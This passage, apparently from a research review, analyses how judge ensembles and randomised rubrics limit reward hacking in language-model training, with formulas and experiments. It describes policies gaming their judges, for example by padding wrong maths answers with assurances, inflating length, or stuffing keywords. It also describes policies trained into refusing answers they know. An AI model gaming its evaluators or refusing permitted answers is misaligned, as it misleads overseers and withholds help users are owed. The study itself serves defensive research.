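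Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, tested how drift in judges' scales affects combined scores. They used ten prompted judges, each scoring one aspect of an answer, such as truthfulness or clarity, to predict ratings from a language model that played 14 kinds of people. When they distorted the judges' scales but kept the order of the scores, the plain mean explained up to 40% less of the variance in the ratings. Combinations fitted to the ratings were more stable.

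With undistorted scores, the best single judge explained 35% of the variance, the mean of all ten explained 50%, and a small neural network that combined their scores explained 58%. Part of the ensemble's advantage probably comes from covering ten aspects instead of one. The experiment did not optimise anything against the judges, so it does not show which combination is hardest to game.

### The effective number of judges

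Once the scores share a scale, the value of an ensemble depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated. Suppose each of J judges has an error with mean zero and variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of their mean error adds up J variances and J(J − 1) covariances:

variance of mean error = [ Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ² ] / J² = σ² · [ 1 + (J − 1)ρ ] / J

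Independent judges would have a mean error with variance σ²/J. The ensemble is therefore worth

effective number of judges = J / ( 1 + (J − 1)ρ )

| Correlation ρ | 2 judges | 5 judges | 20 judges | Upper limit, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 4.17 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

Adding a judge can also make the mean worse if the new judge is less accurate. Suppose the errors of a new judge B have a standard deviation k times that of judge A's errors, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The mean of the two has a smaller error variance than A alone only if k² + 2ρk < 3. At ρ = 0.5, B's standard deviation must be less than about 1.3 times A's.

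Judges can share an exploit even when the average correlation between their errors is low. In the simple example, suppose both judges score the exploit 1.0 too high and also make independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 on every answer. Because exploits make up only 1% of answers, the correlation between the judges' errors is 0.2. By the formula, the two judges are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, but they give no protection against the exploit.

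Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a related result for training. They consider a policy that is optimal, under a KL penalty, for the mean score of n reward models drawn independently from the same source, such as repeated training runs. As n grows, the policy's gold score approaches that of a policy trained on the source's average score, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The ensemble therefore approaches the ideal result if the average score equals the gold score, but adding reward models does not remove any bias in that average.

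Suppose repeated training runs produced judges that scored the exploit anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0, with an average of 0.7. The mean score from many such judges would be close to 0.7, still above the good answer's 0.6. The minimum score would fall towards 0.4, so taking the minimum can help when judges share a bias that varies in size.

The guarantee may also need a very large n. For scores between 0 and 1, the worst-case constant in front of 1/√n grows like exp(2/β)/β, which is almost five billion at β = 0.1.

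### What agreement cannot reveal

Developers might hope to spot exploits by looking for answers on which the judges disagree. Afrin and Shihab show why this works for only part of the error. They write judge j's error on an answer as

error of judge j = c + u_j

Here c is the shared error and u_j is specific to the judge. If all these parts are independent, then

variance of mean error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

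average disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1) / J

Disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for the same answer. Averaging the scores reduces the errors specific to each judge, which are the only errors that cause disagreement. Shared errors remain in full in the mean without causing any disagreement.

A more sophisticated statistic also cannot recover the judges' shared error from the scores alone, because raising an answer's assumed true quality by some amount h and lowering every judge's assumed error by h leaves the scores unchanged. In the simple example, both judges score the exploit 1.0, which is also the score that accurate judges would give an excellent answer. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the judges err.

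Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that this matters more under optimisation because it can move the policy towards answers far from the judges' training data. Judges in an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases but may make the same mistake about these answers.

Agreement is still informative on ordinary tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had been labelled by 100 people, whose majority view counted as correct. The panel's majority vote was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine models agreed and on 63.1% of the others. The models were therefore unanimously wrong on about one in eleven of the items they agreed on, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong on the same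 item.

### How selection enlarges the remaining error

The winner's curse of best-of-N also applies to an ensemble's mean score. Afrin and Shihab bound how far this score overstates the quality of the selected answer:

average overstatement ≤ constant bias + √( 2v · log N )

The bound assumes that large mean errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance v. More precisely, for every number t, the average of exp(t · error) must be at most exp(t²v/2). The proof has three steps.

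1. For positive t, the exponential of t times the largest of N errors is at most the sum of all N exponentials.
2. The average largest error is therefore at most (log N)/t + tv/2.
3. The value of t that makes this smallest is √(2 log N / v), which gives √(2v · log N).

The selected answer's quality falls short of the best answer's by at most twice this amount on average, whatever the constant bias.

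For normally distributed errors with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the square-root term is as follows.

| Judges | N = 16 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Unlimited | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Even with an unlimited number of judges, the upper bound on quality loss for 256 answers is the same as for one judge and 16 answers. In simulations with normally distributed errors, actual losses were at most 12% of their bounds.

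Rare exploits require a v much larger than the variance of the judge's error. In the simple example, judge A's error has a variance of 0.0099. Using this as v would put the overstatement at N = 64 below 0.30, but it is actually 0.475. The smallest v that satisfies the assumption is about 0.107, almost 11 times the variance.

The bound also assumes a fixed policy, or a search that adapts without making the judges less reliable. Training can break this condition.

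### Errors in the gold judge

Measuring a shared error requires a gold score, but gold judges make mistakes too. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in the gold judge looks exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. If the gold judge scores an answer 0.3 too low, every other judge appears to score it 0.3 too high. Noise with variance τ² therefore adds τ² to the measured variance of the mean error but doesn't change how much the judges disagree.

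Four judges with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6 independent judges. If the gold judge's noise has a variance of 0.5, the measured correlation rises to 0.67, and the four judges appear equivalent to only 1.33.

Noise in a single gold measure can inflate the estimated variance of the judges' mean error. A second gold measure can correct this if the two measures' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. Researchers calculate each judge's error against each measure and take the covariance between the two versions. In a simulation where the true variance of the mean error was 0.625, a single noisy gold measure gave estimates of up to 1.626, while the corrected estimates were between 0.621 and 0.623.

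Real gold judges may not meet these conditions. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as gold judges. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school maths and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model must be a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts. The researchers suggest pairing measures that work differently, such as an answer key and a judge, but open-ended tasks have no answer key.

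### Audits with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles drawn from five small reward models in three families, using best-of-32. On 200 test prompts, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, with a reward model from another family as the gold judge. Noise in the gold judge may have lowered that figure. Compared with a single judge, the four-judge ensemble reduced the overstatement of the selected answer's score by 33% for one policy and 46% for another. It reduced the loss in quality relative to the best available answer by only 10% and 16%.

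A second audit used 120 grade-school maths problems and an answer key. For 37% of the problems, at least one of the 32 answers was right.

| Rule, five judges | Problems with a right answer selected |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, chosen on other data | 7.5% |
| CARE, which models causes of shared error | 9.2% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |
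| Weights chosen to minimise error variance | 10.8% |

No aggregation rule was reliably better or worse than the plain mean. The mean of all five judges beat the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The test had little power to separate the rules because the policy, a 360-million-parameter model, solved only 3% of the problems per attempt.

### How similar different models' errors are

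Larger studies have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, mostly on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

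These agreement rates can't replace ρ in the formula, but another of their experiments gives a correlation. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared the ratings with human ones. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Five such judges would be worth 1.4 independent ones. Noise in the human ratings probably accounts for part of the correlation, since people also disagree about résumés.

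The average correlation among the nine models in Kohli's panel was 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although developers would need labelled data to identify that model.

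Doubtful labels do not explain most of this correlation. The panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, and to 1.99 on a preference benchmark with fixed correct answers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

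A similarity of 0 means that two models agree as often as expected of independent models with the same accuracies. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, even in comparisons limited to models from different developers.

### Choosing the members

Choosing judges from different companies helped only a little in Kohli's panel. The average correlation was 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each family, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.93 independent judges, while seven models with the panel's average correlation would be equivalent to 2.09.

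Kim and colleagues found somewhat larger effects on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where being from the same company raised models' agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, so choosing the most accurate judges may reduce the ensemble's diversity. Asking judges to reason before answering doesn't necessarily help either, since it raised the average correlation in Kohli's panel to 0.46.

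Judges should also differ from the policy. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after accounting for the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. An ensemble of judges that resemble the policy may therefore accept the policy's mistakes.

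For reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues found that differences in pretraining matter more than differences in fine-tuning. Two reward models pretrained with different seeds, and so with different random initial weights and different samples of the pretraining data, chose different answers in more than half of best-of-16 selections. Such variety takes a lot of compute because each ensemble member needs its own pretraining run.

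Developers with gold scores for a sample of answers can estimate the correlations between judges' errors directly and add a judge only if it lowers the variance of the mean error. The sample should include answers from late in training, because correlations on ordinary answers are a poor guide to exploits that the policy has yet to discover.

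## What ensembles have achieved in practice

In most experiments, selecting answers or training models with an ensemble of judges has produced better answers than using its average member alone. Whether an ensemble also stops gaming depends on how researchers build it and how hard they optimise against it. Reward-model ensembles clearly succeeded in 2023 and 2024, but several panels of language models failed in 2026 when researchers used them as the training reward.

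### Five reward models with the same pretraining

Coste and colleagues adapted the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the gold judge to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, then trained five much smaller reward models on these labels. All five started from the same pretrained model and used the same data, differing only in the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. Because human annotators often disagree on a quarter of such pairs, the researchers also ran the experiments with 25% of the labels reversed.

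For best-of-N, the researchers sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt from a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. With correct labels, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models reached gold scores up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models. With some labels reversed, the advantage reached about 75%. Averaging the ensemble's scores did not fully prevent gaming in this noisier case, and the gold score eventually fell. It did not fall when the researchers used the minimum score or subtracted half the variance from the mean. They compared the methods at the largest N, so part of the advantage may come from avoiding damage that a smaller N would also have avoided.

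In PPO training, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising variance across its scores only reduced gaming. Adding a KL penalty of β = 0.01 stopped it, with no notable loss in the gold score. Single reward models needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which considerably lowered the gold score.

The simple example shows why an ensemble and a KL penalty work well together. Suppose every judge in the ensemble overrates the exploit, but the lowest score it receives is 0.65, compared with 1.0 from judge A. That is still above the good answer's 0.6, so training to the optimum without a penalty would produce only exploits. With β = 0.1, exploits make up 2.8% of the optimal policy's answers, and the average true value is 0.560. With judge A alone and the same β, exploits make up 49% and the average true value is 0.294.

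The ensembles also helped when Coste and colleagues used more preference data or larger reward models, up to 1.3 billion parameters. But their setup favours ensembles in two ways. They randomly reversed some labels, adding noise that combining several models can reduce. The gold judge also supplied the labels, as in the 2022 experiments, so the gold score can't reveal weaknesses that the smaller models learned from it.

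### Reward models with separate pretraining

For two of their three tasks, Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences instead of a gold model's labels. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Some ensembles combined five reward models with separate pretraining, while others combined five that shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning.

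On ordinary test answers, the 25 reward models for a task were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Their ratings diverged on answers that one of them had selected from many. Models that shared the selecting model's pretraining rated these answers more highly than separately pretrained models did, which suggests that models with the same pretraining share some errors. Using larger reward models did not close this gap.

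In one study of Reddit post summarisation, best-of-N summaries chosen by the mean score of five separately pretrained models beat the original policy's summaries 90% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% for five models with shared pretraining and 85.3% for the average single model.

A larger T5 model trained on the same preferences scored these comparisons, so it may have shared the judges' errors. A check with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on the preference data, also favoured ensembles over single models, both for summaries and for chat assistant answers. However, separate pretraining made a statistically significant difference only for the summaries.

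Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from their starting point than best-of-N did, and gaming became visible. Scores from the larger T5 model fell most often when policies were trained against single reward models, but they also fell in many runs with ensembles whose members shared pretraining. With separately pretrained members, they fell only when the members were the smallest size. PaLM 2's scores revealed more gaming than the T5 model's, so evaluators trained on the same preferences as the judges can miss some of it.

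The choice of combining rule made little difference in these experiments. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. With reversed labels, by contrast, the mean was the weakest rule. The amount of noise in each judge may explain the difference, since cautious rules did slightly better than the mean for summaries when the reward models were small.

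### Exploits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for changes in the answers that the ensemble should have discouraged. They found five, spread over three tasks.

- The chat assistant began to write lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training against the ensemble, the share was roughly 50%.
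- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the original post. People had preferred summaries that were slightly longer and copied slightly more, but nowhere near as much as the trained policy did.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary that says less has fewer chances to be wrong.

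Policies trained against individual ensemble members mostly changed in the same ways, so combining the members' scores could not prevent those changes. Ensembles also produced only small gains on the factual accuracy task. The researchers suspect that all the reward models favoured the simple strategy of writing very little.

The longer Reddit summaries and the copying exaggerate weak patterns in the preference data, much as Gao and colleagues had suggested for length. Five reward models trained on the same preference data can all learn these patterns. Pretraining the models separately changes how each represents an answer, but it doesn't add the missing examples of summaries that are much too long. Patterns in the preference data don't explain the lists, because lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. They also don't explain the shorter news summaries, because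 the judges of factual accuracy learned from labelled examples of whether one text follows from another, not from preferences.

### Merged and partly shared reward models

Researchers have also looked for ways to get the benefits of an ensemble without running several complete models. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) introduced one in *WARM*, which averages the weights of several reward models. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), averaging makes the judge more reliable on answers unlike its training data. But the averaged models share their pretraining, as did the members of the less effective ensembles in the T5 experiments.

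Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, let the members share almost everything. One network, the backbone, converts an answer into a list of numbers F. Several small final layers, called heads, each turn F into a score with their own weights h:

score from head j = h_j · F

The mean of three such scores is (h₁ + h₂ + h₃)/3 · F, the same score that a single head with averaged weights would give. The minimum, which Ahmed and colleagues used, can't be reduced to one head in this way.

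In one experiment, a 1.3-billion-parameter policy was trained with PPO against three kinds of judge: a single reward model, three full reward models, and one backbone with three heads. Each reward model and the shared backbone were built on a model as large as the policy, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model gave the gold scores. With the single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The three-headed model largely avoided this fall and reached gold scores similar to those of the three full models, averaged over three runs. It also needed only one pass through the preference data, while the full models received three.

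The experiment covers one dataset of fairly simple instructions. If the backbone represents an exploit in the same way as a good answer, each head gives both the same score. Separate adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights inside the network, can change that representation. *UMM-RM* cites a comparison in which ensembles with separate adapters resisted gaming better than ensembles with separate heads.

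### Language-model panels for selection

Some of the best recent results with language-model judges come from selecting answers without training. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested panels of models from different families on reasoning problems. The panel's majority verdict was better at selecting answers than trained reward models, both on the kinds of problem the reward models had been trained for and on others. Three or four models were enough for the full benefit, and the method needed no labelled data.

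The size of the majority was also useful, because the system could decline to answer or spend more computation on a problem when the panel was split. This signal failed when the models shared a misconception, as they did on parts of GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, because the panel could then agree unanimously on a wrong answer.

In Afrin and Shihab's maths audit, an ensemble of five reward models picked slightly more right answers than a single model did, but it had a larger effect on the accuracy of the winning score. After the researchers adjusted for constant differences between the judges, the ensemble overstated the selected answer's quality by 0.107 less than single judges did on average (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139), on a scale where a right answer counts as 1. An ensemble can therefore help estimate how good the selected answers are even when it barely improves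 the selection.

Training is a harder test of an ensemble than selection is, because it can keep changing the policy until every judge accepts the policy's wrong answers.

### Language-model panels as the training reward

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on grade-school maths. A judge read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log probability the judge gave to "Yes". In the first experiments, the model being trained judged its own solutions. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward came from the answer key.

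With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had started padding wrong solutions with assurances that the result was the only logical conclusion, or repeating its final answer many times.

The researchers then added three judges from other families: Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. These stayed fixed during training, while the policy itself remained the fourth judge. The reward was the average of the four judges' log probabilities. It rose more smoothly than before, but accuracy again collapsed late in training, and the policy rediscovered empty reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

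Averaging logarithms should have given a single dissenting judge considerable influence. If three judges put the probability of "Yes" at 99% and the fourth puts it at 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had put it at 31%. The collapse suggests that few of the judges gave the exploits a very low probability of "Yes". The evidence comes from one policy and one set of judges, and accuracy had already fallen when the researchers used SmolLM3 as the only judge.

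*More Convincing, Not More Correct* tested a stricter rule on similar maths problems. A Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model judged each answer without seeing the reference answer, and an answer passed only if all three accepted it. Over two rounds of training, the policy learned to prefer accepted answers to rejected ones. The share of its wrong answers that passed rose from 41.2% to 73.3%, while its accuracy did not change. The share accepted by a larger Qwen model, which was not used in the reward, also rose, from 56% to 85%.

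This can happen when all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Each judge alone then accepts 50% of wrong answers, and all three accept (0.8³ + 0.2³)/2 = 26%. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, all three accept 0.8³ ≈ 51%, although the judges have not changed. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* proves that, under the same assumptions, making wrong answers more plausible never lowers the share that passes, whatever threshold the vote uses.

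The setting left a lot of room for gaming. The policy had to answer without reasoning first, so only about 20% of its answers were right. A judge's pass rate can exceed the policy's accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. When policies could reason first and judged their own answers, accuracy was much higher and the pass rate exceeded it by only 9 to 13 percentage points. The test of the three-judge reward was also small, with 128 questions and three runs.

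More judges can also make the reward less informative. *EvoLM* (2026), in which a model learns to write rubrics for judges, compared a single judge with five small ones. It tried averaging, voting, a penalty for disagreement and two rules based on score margins. The policy trained with a single judge averaged 69.3% on a set of benchmarks, while the multi-judge setups gave between 66.2% and 67.7%. The researchers suspect that the judges used their scales differently, so averaging the scores distorted the order of the answers. They evaluated all the rubrics with one small judge, which may have favoured rubrics written for a single judge.

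### When a vote rejects right answers

Judges can also share the opposite mistake and reject good answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this in 814 training runs with two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The policies answered short factual questions from memory or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5.

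At their usual settings, the judges accepted many wrong answers, so the policies learned to answer almost everything. To teach the policies to abstain, the researchers made the judges stricter. In the strictest setting, a judge accepted only the 35% of the original policy's answers that it scored as most likely to be right. One judge gave a probability of 0.96 that Rome was the capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected the answer because the threshold was about 0.98.

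The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states that Llama answered correctly, but this judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama responded "I don't know" to 98% of the other questions about such capitals that it had previously answered correctly, although none of them had appeared in training. It still answered almost all questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer to 94% of the questions it had declined, so training had not erased the information.

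To test whether those 12 verdicts were the cause, they used a more lenient judge and set the 12 verdicts by hand, keeping everything else the same. Llama refused 5% of the questions about former capitals when the judge accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them all.

The researchers then trained with a majority vote of five judges from different developers, which they made equally strict. The table gives the share of capitals each policy knew before training but refused to name afterwards.

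| Source of the reward | Former capitals, Qwen | Former capitals, Llama | Present-day capitals, Qwen | Present-day capitals, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strict Qwen judge | 82% | 98% | 4% | 1% |
| Strict Mistral judge | 64% | 94% | 5% | 6% |
| Strict Gemma judge | 56% | 91% | 3% | 1% |
| Strict OLMo judge | 53% | 89% | 5% | 5% |
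| Strict majority of five judges | 85% | 95% | 14% | 4% |
| Policy's own majority answer | 9% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

For the Qwen policy, the vote did more damage than any of the four strict judges alone. The judges tended to reject the same correct answers. When one of the four judges in the table rejected a correct answer on this dataset, 76% to 88% of the time at least two of the other three also rejected it. The vote therefore rejected 11 of the 12 training answers for Qwen and 10 for Llama.

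This failure is over-rejection, not gaming. The policy moved towards "I don't know", which earned exactly the 0.5 that the researchers had chosen for it, because the judge underrated right answers. If a judge accepts only one in 12 right answers of some kind, those answers earn 0.08 on average, while abstaining earns 0.5. Searching for answers with inflated scores would not reveal the problem. Neither would overall accuracy and abstention rates, because the strict judges mainly changed which questions the policies refused, not how many.

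Combining judges removes only the mistakes they don't share, so ensembles can still be gamed and can still reject good answers. Stricter rules, such as requiring a unanimous vote to accept an answer, make gaming harder but cause more good answers to be rejected.

Shared mistakes also had more influence beyond the training questions. Yue and Vance found that wrongly accepted answers had 9% as much effect on new questions as on the training questions when the mistakes were specific to one judge, and 26% as much when mistakes that the judges shared were included. They attribute most of the shared mistakes to the form of the answer and the kind of question, which a policy can recognise in new prompts.

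The last row of the table comes from a different kind of vote, taken among the policy's own answers. Before training, the policy answered each question 32 times. If at least 20 of the answers agreed, the researchers rewarded that answer, and otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". They used no judge or answer key. On new questions, these policies did almost as well as policies trained with the answer key, with an average difference of 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. The threshold has to suit the policy. Qwen was overconfident on one dataset and needed a stricter threshold.

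All these results concern short factual answers. The researchers also tried a task about refusing requests, but there the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular kinds of request, so it is unclear whether the same thing happens in open-ended writing.

### When an ensemble is likely to help

An ensemble needs members that disagree about the answers optimisation produces. Developers can test this by training a policy against one judge and having the others score the result. In the T5 experiments, reward models increasingly disagreed about the policy's summaries as training continued, especially if they had separate pretraining, so combining them could correct some errors. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, by contrast, a policy trained on a Qwen model's verdicts also got more wrong answers past the other judges. Llama's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 48% to 57%,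 and Gemma's from 76% to 92%. Nearly half of the wrong answers that all three judges newly accepted had replaced answers that none of them had accepted.

The judges should also be of similar quality, unless developers cannot tell which is best. The panels in *LLMs as a Jury* did not beat their strongest member when the others were much weaker. In the experiments by Yue and Vance, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the only judge avoided the refusals that the vote of five smaller judges caused.

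The benefit of a more accurate ensemble also depends on how many answers developers let it accept. The five-judge vote separated right from wrong answers better than its members did. For the Llama policy, it ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a wrong one 90% of the time, compared with 82% to 87% for single judges. But 83% of Llama's original answers were right, so any judge that accepts only 35% of the answers must reject at least 58% of the right ones. Yue and Vance calculated the effect of relaxing the vote until it accepted as many wrong answers as single judges do when they accept half of all answers. The relaxed vote would reject 30% of Llama's right answers, compared with 41% to 43% for the single judges. It would also reject 4 of the 12 former capitals. They did not train a policy with the relaxed vote.

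Giving the judge some correct answers may protect training better than adding more judges. In the setup where the policy judged its own solutions, Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the correct answer for 10% of the training problems, and accuracy stayed stable during long training. With answers for only 1% of the problems, accuracy declined slightly, whereas it had collapsed with four judges and no answers.

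## Randomising the judge's prompt and rubric

Randomisation changes how the judge scores answers from one training step to the next, so that an exploit does not earn a reward every time. Unlike an ensemble, it need not use more compute than a single judge, because each answer still needs only one verdict.

When the judge's prompt and rubric are fixed, a policy can keep reusing a trick that raises its score. Yang and colleagues point out that rubrics often repeat general criteria, such as "well-organized", across many prompts. A policy that learns to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can then earn the same reward on all of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar case involving a system that rewrites an agent's prompt to raise a judge's score. The judge heavily weighted certain keywords, so the system made the agent wrap every explanation in stock text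 full of them.

Developers usually keep the judging fixed on purpose. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) used one judge prompt, a low sampling temperature of 0.1 and the same rubric for all 32 answers to a question. The researchers wanted to limit random variation in the scores because it makes the advantages noisy.

### What can vary

| What changes | Exploits it may weaken |
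|---|---|
| Wording of the judge's instructions | Tricks that depend on a particular phrase in the prompt |
| Order of answers or criteria | Tricks that rely on the judge favouring a position |
| Criteria that count towards the reward | Tricks that satisfy one criterion cheaply |
| The judge model | Mistakes specific to one model |

Developers also choose whether to randomly pick a version of the judge for each answer or once for each group of answers to the same prompt. Picking one for each answer can make differences between versions of the judge look like differences between answers. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but one version scores everything 0.1 higher than the other. If each version scores four answers, GRPO gives the four with higher scores an advantage of +0.94 and the other four −0.94. If one version scores the whole group, the extra 0.1 cancels out.

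### Averaging, random draws and unanimity

The figures below come from a calculation, not an experiment. Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a hard prompt. Seven are wrong and receive no reward, and the eighth is an exploit. Version A of the judge accepts the exploit and version B rejects it.

With version A alone, the exploit's reward is 1, the group's mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354 (using the sample formula, which divides by seven). The exploit's advantage is therefore 0.875 / 0.354 = 2.47. The two versions can be combined in three ways.

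- **Averaging the verdicts** gives the exploit a reward of 0.5. The mean and the standard deviation also halve, so the advantage is still 2.47.
- **Drawing one version per group** gives an advantage of 2.47 half the time. Otherwise all eight rewards are zero and so is the advantage. The average is 1.24.
- **Requiring both versions to accept** gives the exploit no reward and an advantage of 0.

The difference grows with the number of versions. If an exploit fools only one version in ten, averaging still gives it 2.47, while random draws give it a mean of 0.25.

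Averaging does badly here because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In variants that skip this step, averaging and random draws both give the exploit an average advantage of 0.44. Developers can also lose the benefit of random draws if they replace groups that have no training signal, because on prompts like this one those are exactly the groups in which version B rejected the exploit.

The result also changes when other answers earn a reward. In the next table, both versions accept every good answer, and the remaining answers are wrong.

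| Good answers among the eight | Exploit's advantage, averaging | Exploit's average advantage, random draws | Exploit's advantage, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.47 | 1.24 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.63 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.11 | −0.72 |
| 5 | −0.41 | −0.33 | −1.21 |

Averaging and drawing at random discourage the exploit about equally when there are three good answers, but averaging does slightly better when there are five. Random draws are therefore most useful on hard prompts, which is also where exploits took hold in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues.

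All of these rules treat a correct answer that version B rejects by mistake the same as an exploit that B rejects. If the only correct answer in a group passes version A but not version B, drawing a version at random halves its average advantage, and requiring both versions to accept it removes the advantage.

The simple example with three kinds of answer gives a similar result. Judge A scores the exploit 1.0 and judge B scores it 0.2. In a group with eight good answers, seven weak ones and one exploit, the exploit's advantage is +3.0 under A and −2.4 under B. Drawing one of the two judges at random therefore gives the exploit an average advantage of +0.3, compared with +0.7 for a good answer. Averaging the two judges' scores instead gives the exploit and a good answer the same advantage, +0.9, because their mean scores are equal.

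Random draws do worse in best-of-N, which has no standardisation step. Using A for half the prompts and B for the other half gives an average true value of 0.555 at N = 16, compared with 0.588 for the mean score and 0.600 for the minimum.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues propose rubric dropout, which leaves out a random fraction f of a rubric's criteria at each training step but always keeps at least three. The reward is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that the answer meets. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judging, and developers can also record the full score.

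All answers to a prompt share the same selection of criteria within a step. If each answer had a separate selection, one might get a higher reward than another only because its criteria were easier. Sharing the selection also saves developers from deciding how to rescale the reward when criteria are missing, because any common factor cancels in the advantage.

Yang and colleagues explain the expected benefit with the variance of the training signal. For one answer, let δ_k be its verdict on criterion k (1 or 0) minus the group's average verdict on that criterion, and let w_k be the criterion's weight. If each criterion is dropped independently with probability f, the answer's lead over the group, before division by the standard deviation, has

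average = (1 − f) · Σ w_k δ_k

variance = f(1 − f) · Σ w_k² δ_k²

Suppose one answer leads by 1 on a single criterion with weight 4, and another leads by 1 on four criteria with weight 1 each. Without dropout, both lead by 4. With f = 0.5, both lead by 2 on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The lead that relies on one criterion is therefore noisier, which may slow the learning of narrow tricks. Yang and colleagues offer this as a motivation for the method, not as an established explanation.

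With standardisation, dropout also has a more direct effect. It weakens an answer's lead on one criterion but barely changes a lead on many. Suppose an answer beats seven identical answers on one criterion. With f = 0.5, its advantage is 2.47 half the time and 0 otherwise, as in the calculation with two versions of the judge. If it beats them on eight criteria, at least one of the eight remains 99.6% of the time, and its advantage is then the full 2.47.

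### What dropout achieved

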